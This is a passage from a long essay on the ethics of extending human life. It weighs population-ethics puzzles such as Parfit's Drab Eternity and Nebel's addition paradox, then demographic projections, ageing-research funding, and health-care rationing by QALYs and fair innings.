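MacLean's examples are convincing about how we judge a life from outside, as an obituary writer might, but less so about what is good for the person living it. The toothache would not appear in the obituary, but it was bad for the man who had it, and a dentist had good reason to treat it. MacLean also allows that living longer can increase a person's total well-being "in a sense". The total view counts well-being, so its defenders can accept everything he says about Rembrandt and still count Tillie's six years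 in full.

At least some extra years must matter, even if each matters very little. MacLean thinks it matters that a gifted teacher taught for 40 years instead of five, but that a few years more or less would not affect her achievement "in the slightest degree". If that were true at every stage, we could remove a few years at a time until only five were left without affecting her achievement, which contradicts the claim that the difference between 40 years and five matters.

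MacLean notes that a trip of three months or a year would differ in kind from a fortnight's holiday and have different goals. The same might be true of a life of 200 years, in which someone could be a doctor for 50 years and then learn to build ships. So his argument is strongest against a few extra years and weakens as the extension gets longer, whereas Williams's gets stronger. Neither has shown that an extension between these extremes, perhaps of 50 to 200 years, would be worth little.

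MacLean anticipates the objection that our idea of a full life depends on how long people live. He agrees, but says we have no reason to change the circumstances that set our present standards. This is hard to reconcile with his approval of past gains. He notes that most people in developed countries now expect to see their grandchildren growing up, unlike Americans in 1900, and counts this among the ways our lives have become fuller. He would need to explain why the next such change would not also make our lives fuller.

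Broome thinks longevity is valuable, but MacLean quotes him as saying that he is not sure we would think it better to give a 100-year-old another 100 years than to have a new person live for 100 years.

### The oyster, Haydn and the Drab Eternity

If the value of each year simply adds up, a barely good life can be better than an excellent one, provided it lasts long enough. Kraut (2017) explains in *Oysters and Experience Machines* that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted this, even when comparing a million years of rich human life with the life of an oyster-like creature that has hardly any consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. For example, if a year of excellent human life is worth 100 units and a year as an oyster is worth 0.01, the oyster's life exceeds an 80-year human life in total value after 800,000 years.

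In 1997 Roger Crisp turned this into a story, which BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces. You are a soul waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, popular and cheerful, and die at 77. The alternative is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you choose Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

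Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, considers a similar choice between two human futures. In the Century of Ecstasy, he would live another 100 years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he would live for ever with nothing bad in his life, but nothing better than muzak and potatoes. He thought the Century would be better for him, although every day of the Drab Eternity would be worth living.

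Most people share his preference, but explaining it is difficult. Kraut describes several possibilities:

- The oyster has no conception of itself as lasting over time, so it has one good moment after another without its life getting better as a whole.
- The oyster's pleasure stops being good for it after a while, even though it still feels pleasant.
- Each extra day always adds something, but less and less, so that the total never passes a certain limit.
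- Some goods are of a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of lesser ones.

Kraut prefers the last explanation and thinks our experience of art, love and thought justifies it without further argument. The explanation faces the same difficulty as Parfit's response to the repugnant conclusion, because good things lie on a fairly smooth scale, with no obvious point above which a good outweighs any quantity of the goods below it.

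You can prefer Haydn's life to the oyster's and still think extra oyster years would have some value. The angel makes you choose between two lives, whereas medicine would add years to a life somebody already has. Parfit could prefer the Century of Ecstasy to the Drab Eternity and still accept 50 years of muzak and potatoes afterwards. These cases give a reason not to trade quality for length, for example by living in constant caution to reach 1,000, but no reason to refuse more years of a normal life.

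### Nebel's addition paradox

Nebel (2019) develops a related puzzle about a single person in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*. A couple about to conceive a child, Sally, have three options. The probability p is very small.

| | With probability p | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Wonderful life | Sally never exists |
| Gamble with a safety net | Even better life | Poor life, but worth living |
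| Certainty | Mediocre life | Mediocre life |

Nebel asks which option is best for Sally:

1. The safety net improves the gamble. If Sally is lucky, she has an even better life, and if she is unlucky, she has a life worth living instead of none.
2. If p is small enough, certainty is better than the gamble with a safety net. It would be reckless to accept an almost certain life with a fair amount of discomfort, when Sally could have a painless one, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something wonderful.
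3. So certainty is better for Sally than the original gamble.

This conclusion is not especially shocking, but Nebel argues that it leads to the repugnant conclusion about populations. To keep the numbers small, suppose that a guaranteed mediocre life is better for each person than a one-in-three chance of a wonderful one.

1. A world containing only Ann, who has a wonderful life, is as good as a world containing only Bob, or only Cat, or only Dan, with an equally wonderful life.
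2. So a lottery that creates Bob, Cat or Dan, each with a one-in-three chance, is as good as creating Ann.
3. Creating all three with mediocre lives is better for each of them than the lottery, so it is better overall.
4. So three mediocre lives are better than Ann's wonderful one.

With a more realistic probability of one in a million, a million mediocre lives would be better than one wonderful life, and ten quadrillion mediocre lives would be better than ten billion wonderful ones.

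The obvious premise to reject is that the safety net improves the gamble, and someone who agrees with Broome that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing might reject it. Nebel replies with a coin toss in which one option gives Sally an excellent life if the coin lands heads and otherwise no life, while the other gives her a terrible life if it lands tails and otherwise no life. The first option is clearly better for her, yet however the coin lands, she exists under only one option. Broome's argument seems to imply that neither option could be better for her, so Nebel thinks it must be unsound.

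Rejecting the premise may not be enough, because Francis (2023) reaches the same result without it in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*. *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021) disputes a different step in the argument. If we should ignore extremely small chances, each person can ignore her own chance of a wonderful life, although the lottery guarantees that somebody will have one. An outcome that is better for each person may then not be better overall. Nebel accepts neither the repugnant conclusion nor any particular way of avoiding it.

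The paradox concerns chances of existing, not extra years, but a similar case can be made about extra years. Suppose a patient will have 50 drab years unless she has an operation that offers a tiny chance of the Century of Ecstasy and will otherwise kill her painlessly. If the chance is small enough, she should refuse, even if she thinks no number of drab years could be better than the Century. Nebel calls it irrational to pursue arbitrarily small chances of the best things when the result will almost certainly be worse.

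If Kraut's preferred explanation means that higher goods are infinitely better than lower ones, it faces this problem, because the patient should then prefer any chance of the Century, however small, to the drab years. The idea that drab years add less and less value avoids the problem. Suppose the Century is worth 100 units and any number of drab years is worth less than 10 in total. The patient should then never prefer the drab years to a guaranteed Century, but she should prefer them to a one-in-a-thousand chance of it if they are worth more than 0.1.

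So we do not have to count every added year equally. Years of the same kind can add less and less value to a life, while years that bring something new keep more of theirs. But this does not prevent the repugnant conclusion, because each new person starts again with her first drab year. If a drab life is worth 8 units and never existing counts as zero, 13 such lives have a higher total value than one Century of Ecstasy. Diminishing value within a life can therefore make replacement look better, even when the new lives are much worse.

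### Who would be alive in 500 years

A person might have little reason to want more years, even good ones, if she will have changed beyond recognition by then. Parfit distinguished direct psychological connections, such as memories, from psychological continuity, which needs only overlapping chains of such connections. A 550-year-old woman might remember being 500, and when she was 500 she might have remembered being 450, and so on back to 50, even if at 550 she remembers nothing from age 50. She would be psychologically continuous with her 50-year-old self but hardly connected to her.

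If continuity is what matters, the woman of 50 has as much reason to care about that distant future as about next year. If direct connections matter, as on McMahan's time-relative account, she has less reason to care about it. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's ties to her future weaken by 1 per cent for each year ahead, and that every year is equally good.

| Extra years | Value if all years count fully | Value weighted by present ties |
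|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 63 |
| 500 | 500 | 99 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 |

Twenty more years keep nearly all their value. All the years after the 500th combined are worth less to her now than a single year. A treatment that gave her 500 more years would be worth only about 1.5 times as much as one that gave her 100.

But the weights shift as she ages. At 400, she will be closely tied to her next few years, and another century will be worth 63 to her, just as it was at 50, so losing it will be just as bad for her. Fading ties can explain why someone of 50 has little interest in living to 1,000, but they do not make it less important to save someone who is 400.

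Toddlers have only weak ties to the adults they will become. Their case is therefore good evidence that a future can be worth having even if it contains nothing the person now wants, but weaker evidence that such a future matters as much as the near future. If hardly any ties remained after 500 years, extending a life that far would be more like replacing one person with another, except that the new person would arrive as an adult and the change would be too gradual for anyone to notice a death.

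### How long people say they want to live

In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults about treatments that would let people live to 120. Of these, 56 per cent would not want such a treatment for themselves (BenefitsPRO, 2013). Most people's ideal life span was between 79 and 100 years, and the median was 90, about 11 years more than life expectancy at the time. Yet 68 per cent thought other people might have the treatment (Nature World News, 2013). Perhaps respondents misjudged other people, or were reluctant to admit a wish that sounds selfish.

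A newer survey by the Pew Research Center (2025) covered 8,750 American adults in September 2025. It asked, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" Respondents typed in a number up to 200, and anyone who wanted to live longer than that had to enter 200. The Pew Research Center gives these results:

| Preferred age | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 80 or younger | 25% |
| 81–90 | 29% |
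| 91–100 | 27% |
| 101–120 | 6% |
| 121 or older | 5% |
| No answer | 8% |

The median was again 90 and the mean was 91. Two-thirds wanted to live past 80, but only about one in nine wanted to live past 100. Americans therefore seem to want lives somewhat longer than Callahan's natural span but much shorter than de Grey hopes to give them.

The 2025 question did not mention health, so respondents had to imagine what life at 100 would be like. Many probably imagined being frail. De Grey calls this assumption the Tithonus error, after the Trojan in Greek myth who received eternal life without eternal youth.

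People seem more favourable to slowing ageing when a poll emphasises disease. In a 2013 poll, 41 per cent agreed that treatments to slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120 would be good for society, while 51 per cent disagreed. Kuruc and Manley contrast this with a 2022 poll by Public Policy Polling, which described cellular ageing as a root cause of cancer, dementia and heart disease. In that poll, 69 per cent supported research to prevent or delay all these diseases at once, and 8 per cent opposed it. The comparison is imperfect because the 2022 question did not mention living to 120 and its wording encouraged people to say yes. Neither poll guaranteed good health, so the comparison does not show how many more people would choose to live to 120 if they were sure of staying healthy.

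Surveys like these are also poor evidence of how good the added years would be. Hardly anyone has lived past 110, and nobody has done so in a young body. People prefer ages close to those they see their relatives reach, so the median answer might well rise if life expectancy rose to 110. MacLean would add that even if everyone wanted to live to 100, that would not mean governments should pay for it, because some policy questions depend on moral reasons that we cannot discover by adding up preferences.

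The answers also do not amount to consent. A man of 40 who types "85" into a questionnaire has not agreed to die at 85. At that age he may be in good health and want to keep living, and his death would then be as involuntary as anyone else's.

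## Whether longer lives mean fewer births

The choice between life extension and replacement arises only to the extent that longer lives displace new ones. In Singer's example of the anti-ageing drug, only half as many people can be born, and in the pure case each century added to one person's life displaces a century of someone else's. But if people lived longer and just as many were born, there would be no missing lives to weigh against the added years.

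### Births multiplied by length of life

When a population is neither growing nor shrinking, its size follows a simple formula:

people alive = births per year × average length of life

With 100 million births a year and lives of 80 years, the population is 8 billion. If lives lengthen to 100 years, either the population must grow or births must fall.

| | 80-year lives | 100-year lives, same births | 100-year lives, population capped |
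|---|---|---|---|
| Births per year | 100 million | 100 million | 80 million |
| People alive | 8 billion | 10 billion | 8 billion |
| Births over 1,000 years | 100 billion | 100 billion | 80 billion |

If lifespans rise from 80 to 100 years and the number of births stays the same, as many people live as before and each gets 20 more years. If the population is capped, 20 billion fewer people are born over 1,000 years and the total number of life-years is the same as with 80-year lives, as in the pure case.

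Critics of life extension worry that too many people will be alive at once (overpopulation) and that too few people will ever live (underpopulation). These objections cannot both apply fully to the same future. If births don't fall, the world will be more crowded, but no fewer people will ever live. If births fall enough to prevent crowding, the population will be no larger than before.

Births might also fall by less than 20 per cent, in which case the total view favours longer lives if the added 20 years are as good as the rest. That threshold drops to 11 per cent if the added years are only half as good, and to about 2 per cent if they are a tenth as good.

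### Models of a world without ageing

Longer lives raise the population to a new level, whereas large families can make it grow in every generation. Max More points out in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* that how long people live after having children has no effect on the rate of exponential growth. Suppose nobody died and every couple had one child. A first generation of 8 billion would have 4 billion children, 2 billion grandchildren and so on, and the total would never reach 16 billion.

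In 2010, the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova used Swedish data to estimate what would happen if ageing stopped. As More reports, they began with the 2005 population of 9 million and projected 100 years ahead.

| Scenario | Change in population by 2105 |
|---|---|
| No treatment | −33% |
| Ageing stops at 60 for a tenth of people | −28% |
| The same, but another 1% of people join each year until only 5% refuse | about −13% |
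| Ageing stops at 60 for everyone | +22% |
| From age 40, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a ten-year-old | +47% |

Growth of 22 per cent over a century understates the effect of stopping ageing at 60 for everyone. Without treatment, Sweden's population would shrink to 6 million. Stopping ageing would bring it to about 11 million, over 80 per cent more. A century is also too short to show the full effect, because half of men would live past 134 and half of women past 180, so many of the people treated would still be alive at the end of it.

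The scenarios vary how long people live but not how many children they have. They suggest that a country with low birth rates could absorb much longer lives without becoming very crowded, but they cannot show whether people would still have as many children if they lived longer.

*Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence* (Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues, 2015) models a global scenario in which treatments spread over 20 years, almost eliminate death and illness from disease, and keep people fertile. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) quotes the resulting population as 14.8 billion in 2100, compared with 10.1 billion in the base case. Different assumptions about fertility give a range of 11.6 to 20 billion. People who stay fertile for longer might have more children, or societies might try to reduce births to limit population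 growth. If societies did that, longer lives would displace new ones, even though the population would still be larger than in the base case.

In *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline*, Gietel-Basten, Pothisiri and Scherbov (2025) examine ordinary improvements in health, projecting populations to 2050 without migration. In 13 European countries with shrinking populations, mostly in the east, the combined population would fall from 267.3 million to 233.5 million. If women immediately began having enough children to replace the population, it would fall to 253.2 million. If death rates immediately dropped to Japan's, it would be 265.6 million, almost no decline.

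The researchers chose these countries because better health would help them most. In Spain, where people already live nearly as long as in Japan, matching Japanese death rates would add only about 200,000 people by 2050. The comparison also stops before the additional children would have had many children of their own, so higher fertility would have a much larger effect over a longer period. Still, the study shows how longer lives can make up for a shortfall in births without causing that shortfall.

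### Births are falling anyway

The United Nations expects the world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability that the population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainability think tank, the average is below 2.1 in more than half of all countries. Where few people die young, 2.1 is roughly the replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the last.

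The decline may be faster than the UN expects. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, for the first time in history. They find that most of the fall has happened outside rich countries and among women with less money and schooling, whose larger families used to offset low birth rates elsewhere. In their model, world population peaks in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN projects, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (2026) gives the peak as 9 billion people.

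Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Long-term population projections* that if fertility never recovers, four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. The world's population would exceed 2 billion for only about 400 years. Such a world would have plenty of room for longer lives, which would displace nobody unless they also changed how many children people wanted.

### Kuruc and Manley's 20-year delay

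Kuruc and Manley consider a treatment that delays age-related decline by 20 years. People would spend as long in decline as they do now, so they would live 20 years longer. If everyone used the treatment from 2050, the population would eventually be about 25 per cent larger than otherwise, since 20 years is a quarter of an 80-year life. On the UN's 2022 projections, the population would peak around 2100 instead of in 2086, and would still decline afterwards.

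They estimate that income per head would rise by more than 50 per cent, mainly for two reasons:

- People would work for 60 years instead of 40. With half as many workers again and a matching increase in machinery and buildings, production would rise by 50 per cent while the population rose by 25 per cent. They put the gain per head at 25 per cent, though dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives a gain of 20 per cent.
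- Larger populations are more productive per person. More people have more ideas, which everyone can use at once, and they share fixed costs such as roads. Kuruc and Manley assume that each 1 per cent increase in the number of workers raises income per head by 0.5 per cent, which adds another 25 per cent.

Multiplying a 20 per cent gain by a 25 per cent gain still gives 50 per cent, so the slip hardly affects the total. The assumption about work matters much more. Leaving aside the benefits of a larger population, the results are:

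| Extra years worked, out of 20 | Change in income per head |
|---|---|
| 20 | +20% |
| 10 | 0% |
| 0 | −20% |

Healthy 75-year-olds could work, but many might prefer to retire at 65 as planned, and voters might protect their right to do so. The model by Hughes and colleagues also predicts higher incomes, but only if people retire much later. In some of its scenarios, the average retirement age reaches 114 by 2100.

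The evidence for the benefits of larger populations is harder to assess. Kuruc and Manley cite a study of German refugees whom the Allies settled almost at random after the Second World War. Incomes rose by 0.5 to 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in population. This is good evidence that people benefit from living near more people, but a larger world population might not have the same effect. A separate estimate, based on how populations produce ideas, gives 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. The lowest figure implies an overall income gain of 38 per cent. *The End of Economic Growth?* supports the general idea. It finds that living standards stagnate in standard growth models if the population keeps shrinking.

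Their moral argument does not depend on the exact income figures. They describe the treatment as "adding years, not people", and argue that this is good on nearly every view in population ethics. On the total view, all the added welfare counts. On the average view, average welfare rises because total welfare grows while the number of people who ever live stays the same. On critical-level views, there are no further deductions because no lives are added. On person-affecting views, the benefits count because they go to people who would have existed anyway. Raising the birth rate, by contrast, has little or no value in itself on some of these views.

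They add an argument for people who think miserable lives should get extra weight. If diamonds count as negative and the other suits as positive, a hand of three playing cards can easily have a negative total, but a hand of 30 almost never will. Similarly, if most experiences are good, a longer life has a better chance of being good overall. This seems right for people who have had bad luck, but less so for people whose misfortunes persist, such as someone in chronic pain that no treatment can relieve.

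The near-agreement among the views depends on the number of births staying the same. If the treatment led people to have fewer children, the missing lives would count as a loss on the total view. If it led them to have more, each extra birth would bring another deduction on the critical-level view.

### Whether longer lives could mean more births

Emanuele Ascani argues in *Aging research and population ethics* that research on ageing may be worth even more if new lives count. According to Ascani, most of the research's value comes from bringing forward longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to life expectancy every year. Reaching that point sooner would save people who would otherwise have died just before it.

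Ascani expects this to happen in this century or the next, and so looks at why people have children now. As countries become richer, people have fewer children, which suggests that a shortage of resources does not limit births. If so, saving old people would not prevent births, and people who stayed fertile for longer might have more children. On a person-affecting view, the value of the research is the years it gives existing people. On an impersonal view, such as the total view, its value also includes the lives of any extra children.

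Both steps are uncertain. Birth rates can fall as countries get richer even if costs such as expensive housing still stop some couples from having another child. People with more time to have children might just have them later.

Ascani's focus on the near future also causes a problem because, by Ascani's estimate, the people saved would live for about 1,000 years on average. At a constant risk of death of one in a thousand a year, 82 per cent of those years would come more than 200 years after treatment. If the world reached its population limit by then, most of the added years could displace years that other people would have lived. Ascani accepts that population control might one day be necessary, but thinks technology will keep that limit very far away.

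### Limits on how many people the Earth can support

Ecologists have a reason to expect a limit much sooner. Götmark, Cafaro and O’Sullivan argue in *Aging Human Populations* that the Earth already has more people than it can sustain. They think population growth must end to limit climate change, prevent mass extinction and leave enough fresh water for people and wildlife, and that consuming less per person will not be enough.

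They also dispute the economic case for larger populations. When workers are scarce, wages rise and employers recruit people they had overlooked, including older people. Smaller families can spend more on each child and leave each a larger inheritance. They report that across the 36 mostly rich countries of the OECD, ageing is unrelated to the share of people in work or to changes in income per head.

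None of this is an argument against longer lives, and they regard small families with long-lived members as a goal for every country. But that goal implies fewer births. If the Earth could sustain only 6 billion people, there would be room for 75 million births a year with 80-year lives and 60 million with 100-year lives. Anyone who accepts both the total view and a firm environmental limit therefore has to choose between longer lives and more births.

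Kuruc and Manley reply that resources such as farmland would be much more expensive if scarcity were seriously holding back living standards. On climate change, they argue that a treatment in wide use by 2050 would have little effect on the population before about 2070, when the world will probably be close to carbon neutrality. Hughes and colleagues are more pessimistic. They find that carbon dioxide would exceed 600 parts per million and that it might become nearly impossible to reduce the share of people who are undernourished. But their scenario starts as early as 2020 and adds far more people. Fight Aging!, which supports research on ageing, also suspects that their model allows too little for improvements in technology.

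The timing argument is fairly convincing for a 20-year delay in ageing. The argument from prices is weaker, because most wild species and a stable climate have no market price. The disagreement is also partly moral. Götmark and colleagues count the world as overpopulated if people leave too little land for other species, which could be true even if everyone were becoming richer.

### Having children later

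Longer lives could reduce births even without a cap on population. Suppose 3 billion people are born in each generation, and parents are 30 on average when their children are born. Then there are 100 million births a year, and with 80-year lives the population is 8 billion. Now suppose people live to 100 and each couple has as many children as before, but at an average age of 37.5. Births fall to 80 million a year and the population stays at 8 billion. Over 1,000 years, 20 billion fewer people are born, the same reduction as under a population cap of 8 billion.

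Götmark and colleagues note that later childbearing can offset the effect of longer lives on population size. Later childbearing makes overpopulation less likely but brings back the worry about underpopulation. A treatment that slowed ageing throughout adulthood, or delayed the menopause, might well change when people have children, but one that only helped people over 60 might not.

The effect depends on each generation replacing itself. If each generation is three-quarters the size of the last, a generation of 3 billion has 2.25 billion children, about 1.7 billion grandchildren and so on. All later births add up to about 9 billion, whether the generations are 30 years apart or 40. Having children later would then spread these births over a longer period but not reduce their number, unless a catastrophe ended human history first.

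### What would bring the replacement problem back

For a modest extension this century, the most important evidence would be whether people who expect to live longer have fewer children over their whole lives than similar people who don't. If they do, longer lives would mean fewer new ones even in a world with plenty of room. On the total view, a 20-year extension would still be better unless the number of children per person fell by about 20 per cent, or by less if the added years were worse. None of the projections measures this effect, because each assumes some level of fertility.

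If fertility recovered for good, the problem would also return. Spears and colleagues show that the size at which the population might eventually settle depends on when birth rates begin to rise towards replacement. If people replaced themselves indefinitely and stopped ageing, they would need far more room. With 100 million births a year and an average lifespan of 1,000 years, the population would climb towards 100 billion. Kuruc and Manley expect such growth to be linear and relatively slow, and suggest that people who choose not to age might have to offset any harm their numbers cause.

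If the population limit were 10 billion, lives of 1,000 years would leave room for 10 million births a year, compared with 125 million for lives of 80 years. Over 10,000 years, 100 billion people would be born instead of 1,250 billion. Ending ageing in a long-lasting civilisation could displace new lives on the scale that Singer feared, even if a 20-year delay this century displaced hardly any.

Lewis assumes that the universe can support only a finite amount of life. If our descendants will eventually use up everything that can sustain them, adding a year to somebody's life now could take a year from somebody in the distant future, no matter how empty the world is today. But that can happen only if people survive long enough to reach the limit, and they won't if birth rates stay below replacement forever.

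## What the views recommend for research, health care and access

Governments take a position on the value of longer lives whenever they divide a research budget, ration treatment or decide who may have it. They rarely mention population ethics, but its different theories often support different choices.

### What governments spend on the biology of ageing

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research. Its Division of Aging Biology, which studies how ageing works, received $346 million in fiscal 2025, according to *Realigning for Impact* (2026), a paper from a campaign group, the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) puts the whole NIH budget that year at $47 billion, so the division's share was about 0.7 per cent. Kuruc and Manley put the division's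 2022 budget at $390 million, which suggests that it has not been growing.

The figure leaves out much relevant work. Cancer researchers study ageing cells and cardiologists study ageing arteries, but the NIH files their projects under cancer and heart disease, and nobody has added them up. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives expects the full share would still be below 10 per cent. It wants 3 to 5 per cent of the NIH budget, or $1.5 to $2.4 billion a year, to go to the biology of ageing. Its formula gives half the weight to the burden of disease, 30 per cent to whether research bears on several diseases, and 20 per cent to the chance of success. The group chose those weights itself, and the 30 per cent more or less guarantees that ageing scores well. Its complaint that NIH spending hardly follows the burden of disease is better supported. One analysis it cites found that the best predictor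 of funding in 2019 was funding in 2008.

The newest public programme is PROSPR, run by ARPA-H, a US agency that funds risky medical research. In February 2026 it awarded seven teams contracts worth up to $144 million over five years. A team in San Antonio will test three existing drugs (rapamycin, semaglutide and an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of diabetes drug) on healthy people in their sixties. Other teams will look for biomarkers (measurable signs of ageing) that respond early enough for a trial to take one to three years instead of decades. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes another $25 million for such biomarkers, according to AFAR's *President’s FY2027 Budget request includes $25 million for NIA to support Biomarkers*.

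These sums are small for a field that has achieved so little so far. Leslie (2026) reports in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* that no treatment for ageing has ever passed rigorous tests and won approval. Ten years ago, researchers proposed a trial of the diabetes drug metformin, but they never found the money to start it.

PROSPR aims for more years of good health rather than longer lives. The biologist Steve Austad told Leslie that this was the right choice, and that living longer would be "a fine side effect". This aim also makes the programme easy to support. MacLean sees no value in longevity as such, and Lewis thinks most lives are already long enough, but both could support funding research to prevent dementia.

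### Putting a price on slower ageing

In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) tried to estimate what slower ageing would be worth. They began with the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,150 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $11.5 million to prevent one expected death. Scott and his colleagues used this figure for working-age American adults, combined it with a model of how people choose between work, spending and leisure, and calculated what an American of each age would pay for three kinds of improvement.

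| Age now | One more year of life, with health declining as it does today | One more healthy year in a life of the same length | One more year of life through slower ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | $97,000 | $216,000 | $179,000 |
| 20 | $142,000 | $329,000 | $263,000 |
| 60 | $258,000 | $537,000 | $379,000 |
| 80 | $288,000 | $654,000 | $380,000 |

Adding up the last column over the whole US population and people not yet born gives a value of $38 trillion for slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy. Ten years would be worth $367 trillion. In a later paper, *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, Scott, Ashwin and colleagues estimate the yearly benefit of one extra year at 4 to 5 per cent of GDP across a range of countries.

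No treasury would ever receive this money. The figures express how much people want healthy time, in dollars, and they leave out what the treatments would cost. They also ignore differences in income and health between Americans, and they assume that everyone's ageing slows at once. An earlier estimate by other economists, who phased the gains in, valued 2.2 extra years at only $7.1 trillion for people over 51. When Scott and colleagues matched that study's age group and its other main assumptions, their own method still gave $21 trillion. (Sinclair, a biologist, co-founded a company that develops treatments for ageing.)

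In the model, an extra year is worth twice as much at 80 as at birth, mainly because someone of 80 is more likely than a newborn to reach the ages at which the benefits come. That is consistent with the deprivation account. But the model also discounts distant benefits, whereas on the deprivation account a good year counts the same whenever it comes. The same discounting shrinks the benefits to future generations, who receive only a fifth of the total. The model also takes the number of births as given, so it leaves out the loss that worries a defender of replacement.

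Even a much lower value would justify more research than governments now fund, if the alternative were to do nothing. Suppose the United States spent an extra $2 billion a year for 20 years, or $40 billion in total. Scott and colleagues value the ten-year gain at $7.2 trillion a year, so the spending would be worthwhile if it had a one-in-180 chance of bringing that gain forward by a year. If they have overestimated the value tenfold, it would need a one-in-18 chance. But the alternative is usually other research or other ways of saving lives, and the views in population ethics differ on how these compare.

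- On the total view, research on ageing should get whatever it can use better than its rivals, after subtracting any lives that longer lives displace. If births stay the same, nothing needs subtracting.
- Critical-level views count each displaced life for less, because that life would have carried a deduction. They favour the research more strongly if births fall.
- Person-affecting views care about the date. A treatment that arrives in 2100 will help hardly anybody alive today, and by then most people will owe their existence to a long chain of earlier choices, this one included. These views therefore favour trials of existing drugs over basic biology that may take a lifetime to pay off.
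- Lewis's prioritarianism puts the diseases of children and young adults first, since their victims have had the least life.

The person-affecting result is awkward for campaigners, who often appeal to the interests of living people while asking for money for basic science. They could reply that nobody knows how long basic science will take. They could also use Parfit's principle that it is better if each person benefits more, since that principle doesn't depend on who will exist.

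### Quality-adjusted life-years, age weights and fair innings

Health services need to compare treatments as different as a hip replacement and a cancer drug. Many use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a score for health. A year in full health counts as 1. If a year with chronic back pain counts as 0.9, curing the pain for ten years gains one QALY, the same as one extra year in full health. Kuruc and Manley, who use this example, report that the US government values a healthy year at roughly $100,000 to $150,000.

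The Global Burden of Disease study uses a related measure, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which counts health lost compared with a standard length of life. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives points out that this measure limits the value of any treatment to removing disease within a normal lifespan. DALYs don't count years beyond the standard, whereas QALYs have no such limit. A health ministry that switched from DALYs to QALYs would raise the apparent value of slowing ageing even with no new biological evidence.

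QALYs take no account of age as such, but a patient of 70 usually gains fewer of them than a patient of 20 because she has fewer years left. Harris pressed a well-known flaw in the measure in the 1980s. If a blind man's years count for less than a sighted man's, saving his life gains fewer QALYs, so his blindness also lowers his priority for treatment. A health service can avoid this by counting every year of life saved as a full year, though it must then give up some consistency in how it treats cures.

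Some approaches do use age directly. The first Global Burden of Disease studies used age weights, on which a year lived at 25 counted about 1.5 and a year lived at 80 about 0.5. Their designers reasoned that young and middle-aged adults support everybody else. The 2010 edition dropped the weights, which seems right, since using them meant valuing people partly for their usefulness.

The fair-innings argument, which Harris described with reservations in *The Value of Life* (1985), rests on fairness between people. On this view, some span, say 70 years, counts as a reasonable life. Anyone who dies sooner has missed part of her share, and any years beyond that span are a bonus. When a hospital cannot save everybody, people who have not reached that span should come first. In 1997 the health economist Alan Williams proposed a more gradual version, which gives extra weight to health gains for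 people who can expect fewer lifetime QALYs than normal.

### A patient of 20 and a patient of 70

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a life-saving drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70, who both want to live. The table compares three versions of the choice. In the usual case, the younger patient would live to 80 and the older one to 85. In the second, the younger patient has another disease that will kill her at 25. In the third, the drug also rejuvenates whoever takes it and would give either patient 60 more good years.

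| | Usual case | Younger patient would die at 25 | Rejuvenating drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation account (years gained) | 60 against 15 | 5 against 15 | 60 against 60 |
| Time-relative interest account | 36 against 12 | 4.5 against 12 | 36 against 42 |
| Lewis's square-root weighting | 4.5 against 0.9 | 0.5 against 0.9 | 4.5 against 3.0 |
| Strict fair innings of 70 years | Younger | Younger | Younger |

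In each pair of numbers, the younger patient's comes first. The time-relative row uses invented figures for how strongly a person is tied to her future. These are 0.6 and 0.9 for the younger patient's long and short futures, and 0.7 and 0.8 for the older patient's. The older patient gets a slightly higher figure for the same 60 years because people tend to change more in their twenties than in their seventies. Someone who expects rejuvenation to change a person's character could reverse that result.

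In the usual case every approach saves the younger patient, so hospitals can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. When the younger patient has only five years left and the older has 15, only strict fair innings still saves the younger. A milder version that gives her years extra weight would save her only if each counted more than three times as much as a year for the older patient. The strict rule seems too rigid here, because it would let a woman of 70 lose 15 years so that a younger person could gain one.

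In the case of the rejuvenating drug, both patients would lose equally much by dying, but one has lived only 20 years and the other 70. The deprivation account therefore gives no reason to prefer either. Lewis's weighting and fair innings both favour the younger patient, and most people would probably agree. They can do so without thinking that the older patient's death matters little, since their reason is that one patient has to go without and she has already had 50 more years of life.

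Harris himself was more attracted to the view that the two have equal claims, which a coin toss would respect, because each wants the rest of her life and, not knowing how long it will be, stands to lose everything she has. Cutas similarly holds that the right to life does not allow discrimination based solely on age. That would rule out strict fair innings, but perhaps not a rule based on years gained, since such a rule would also pass over a young patient with a poor prognosis.

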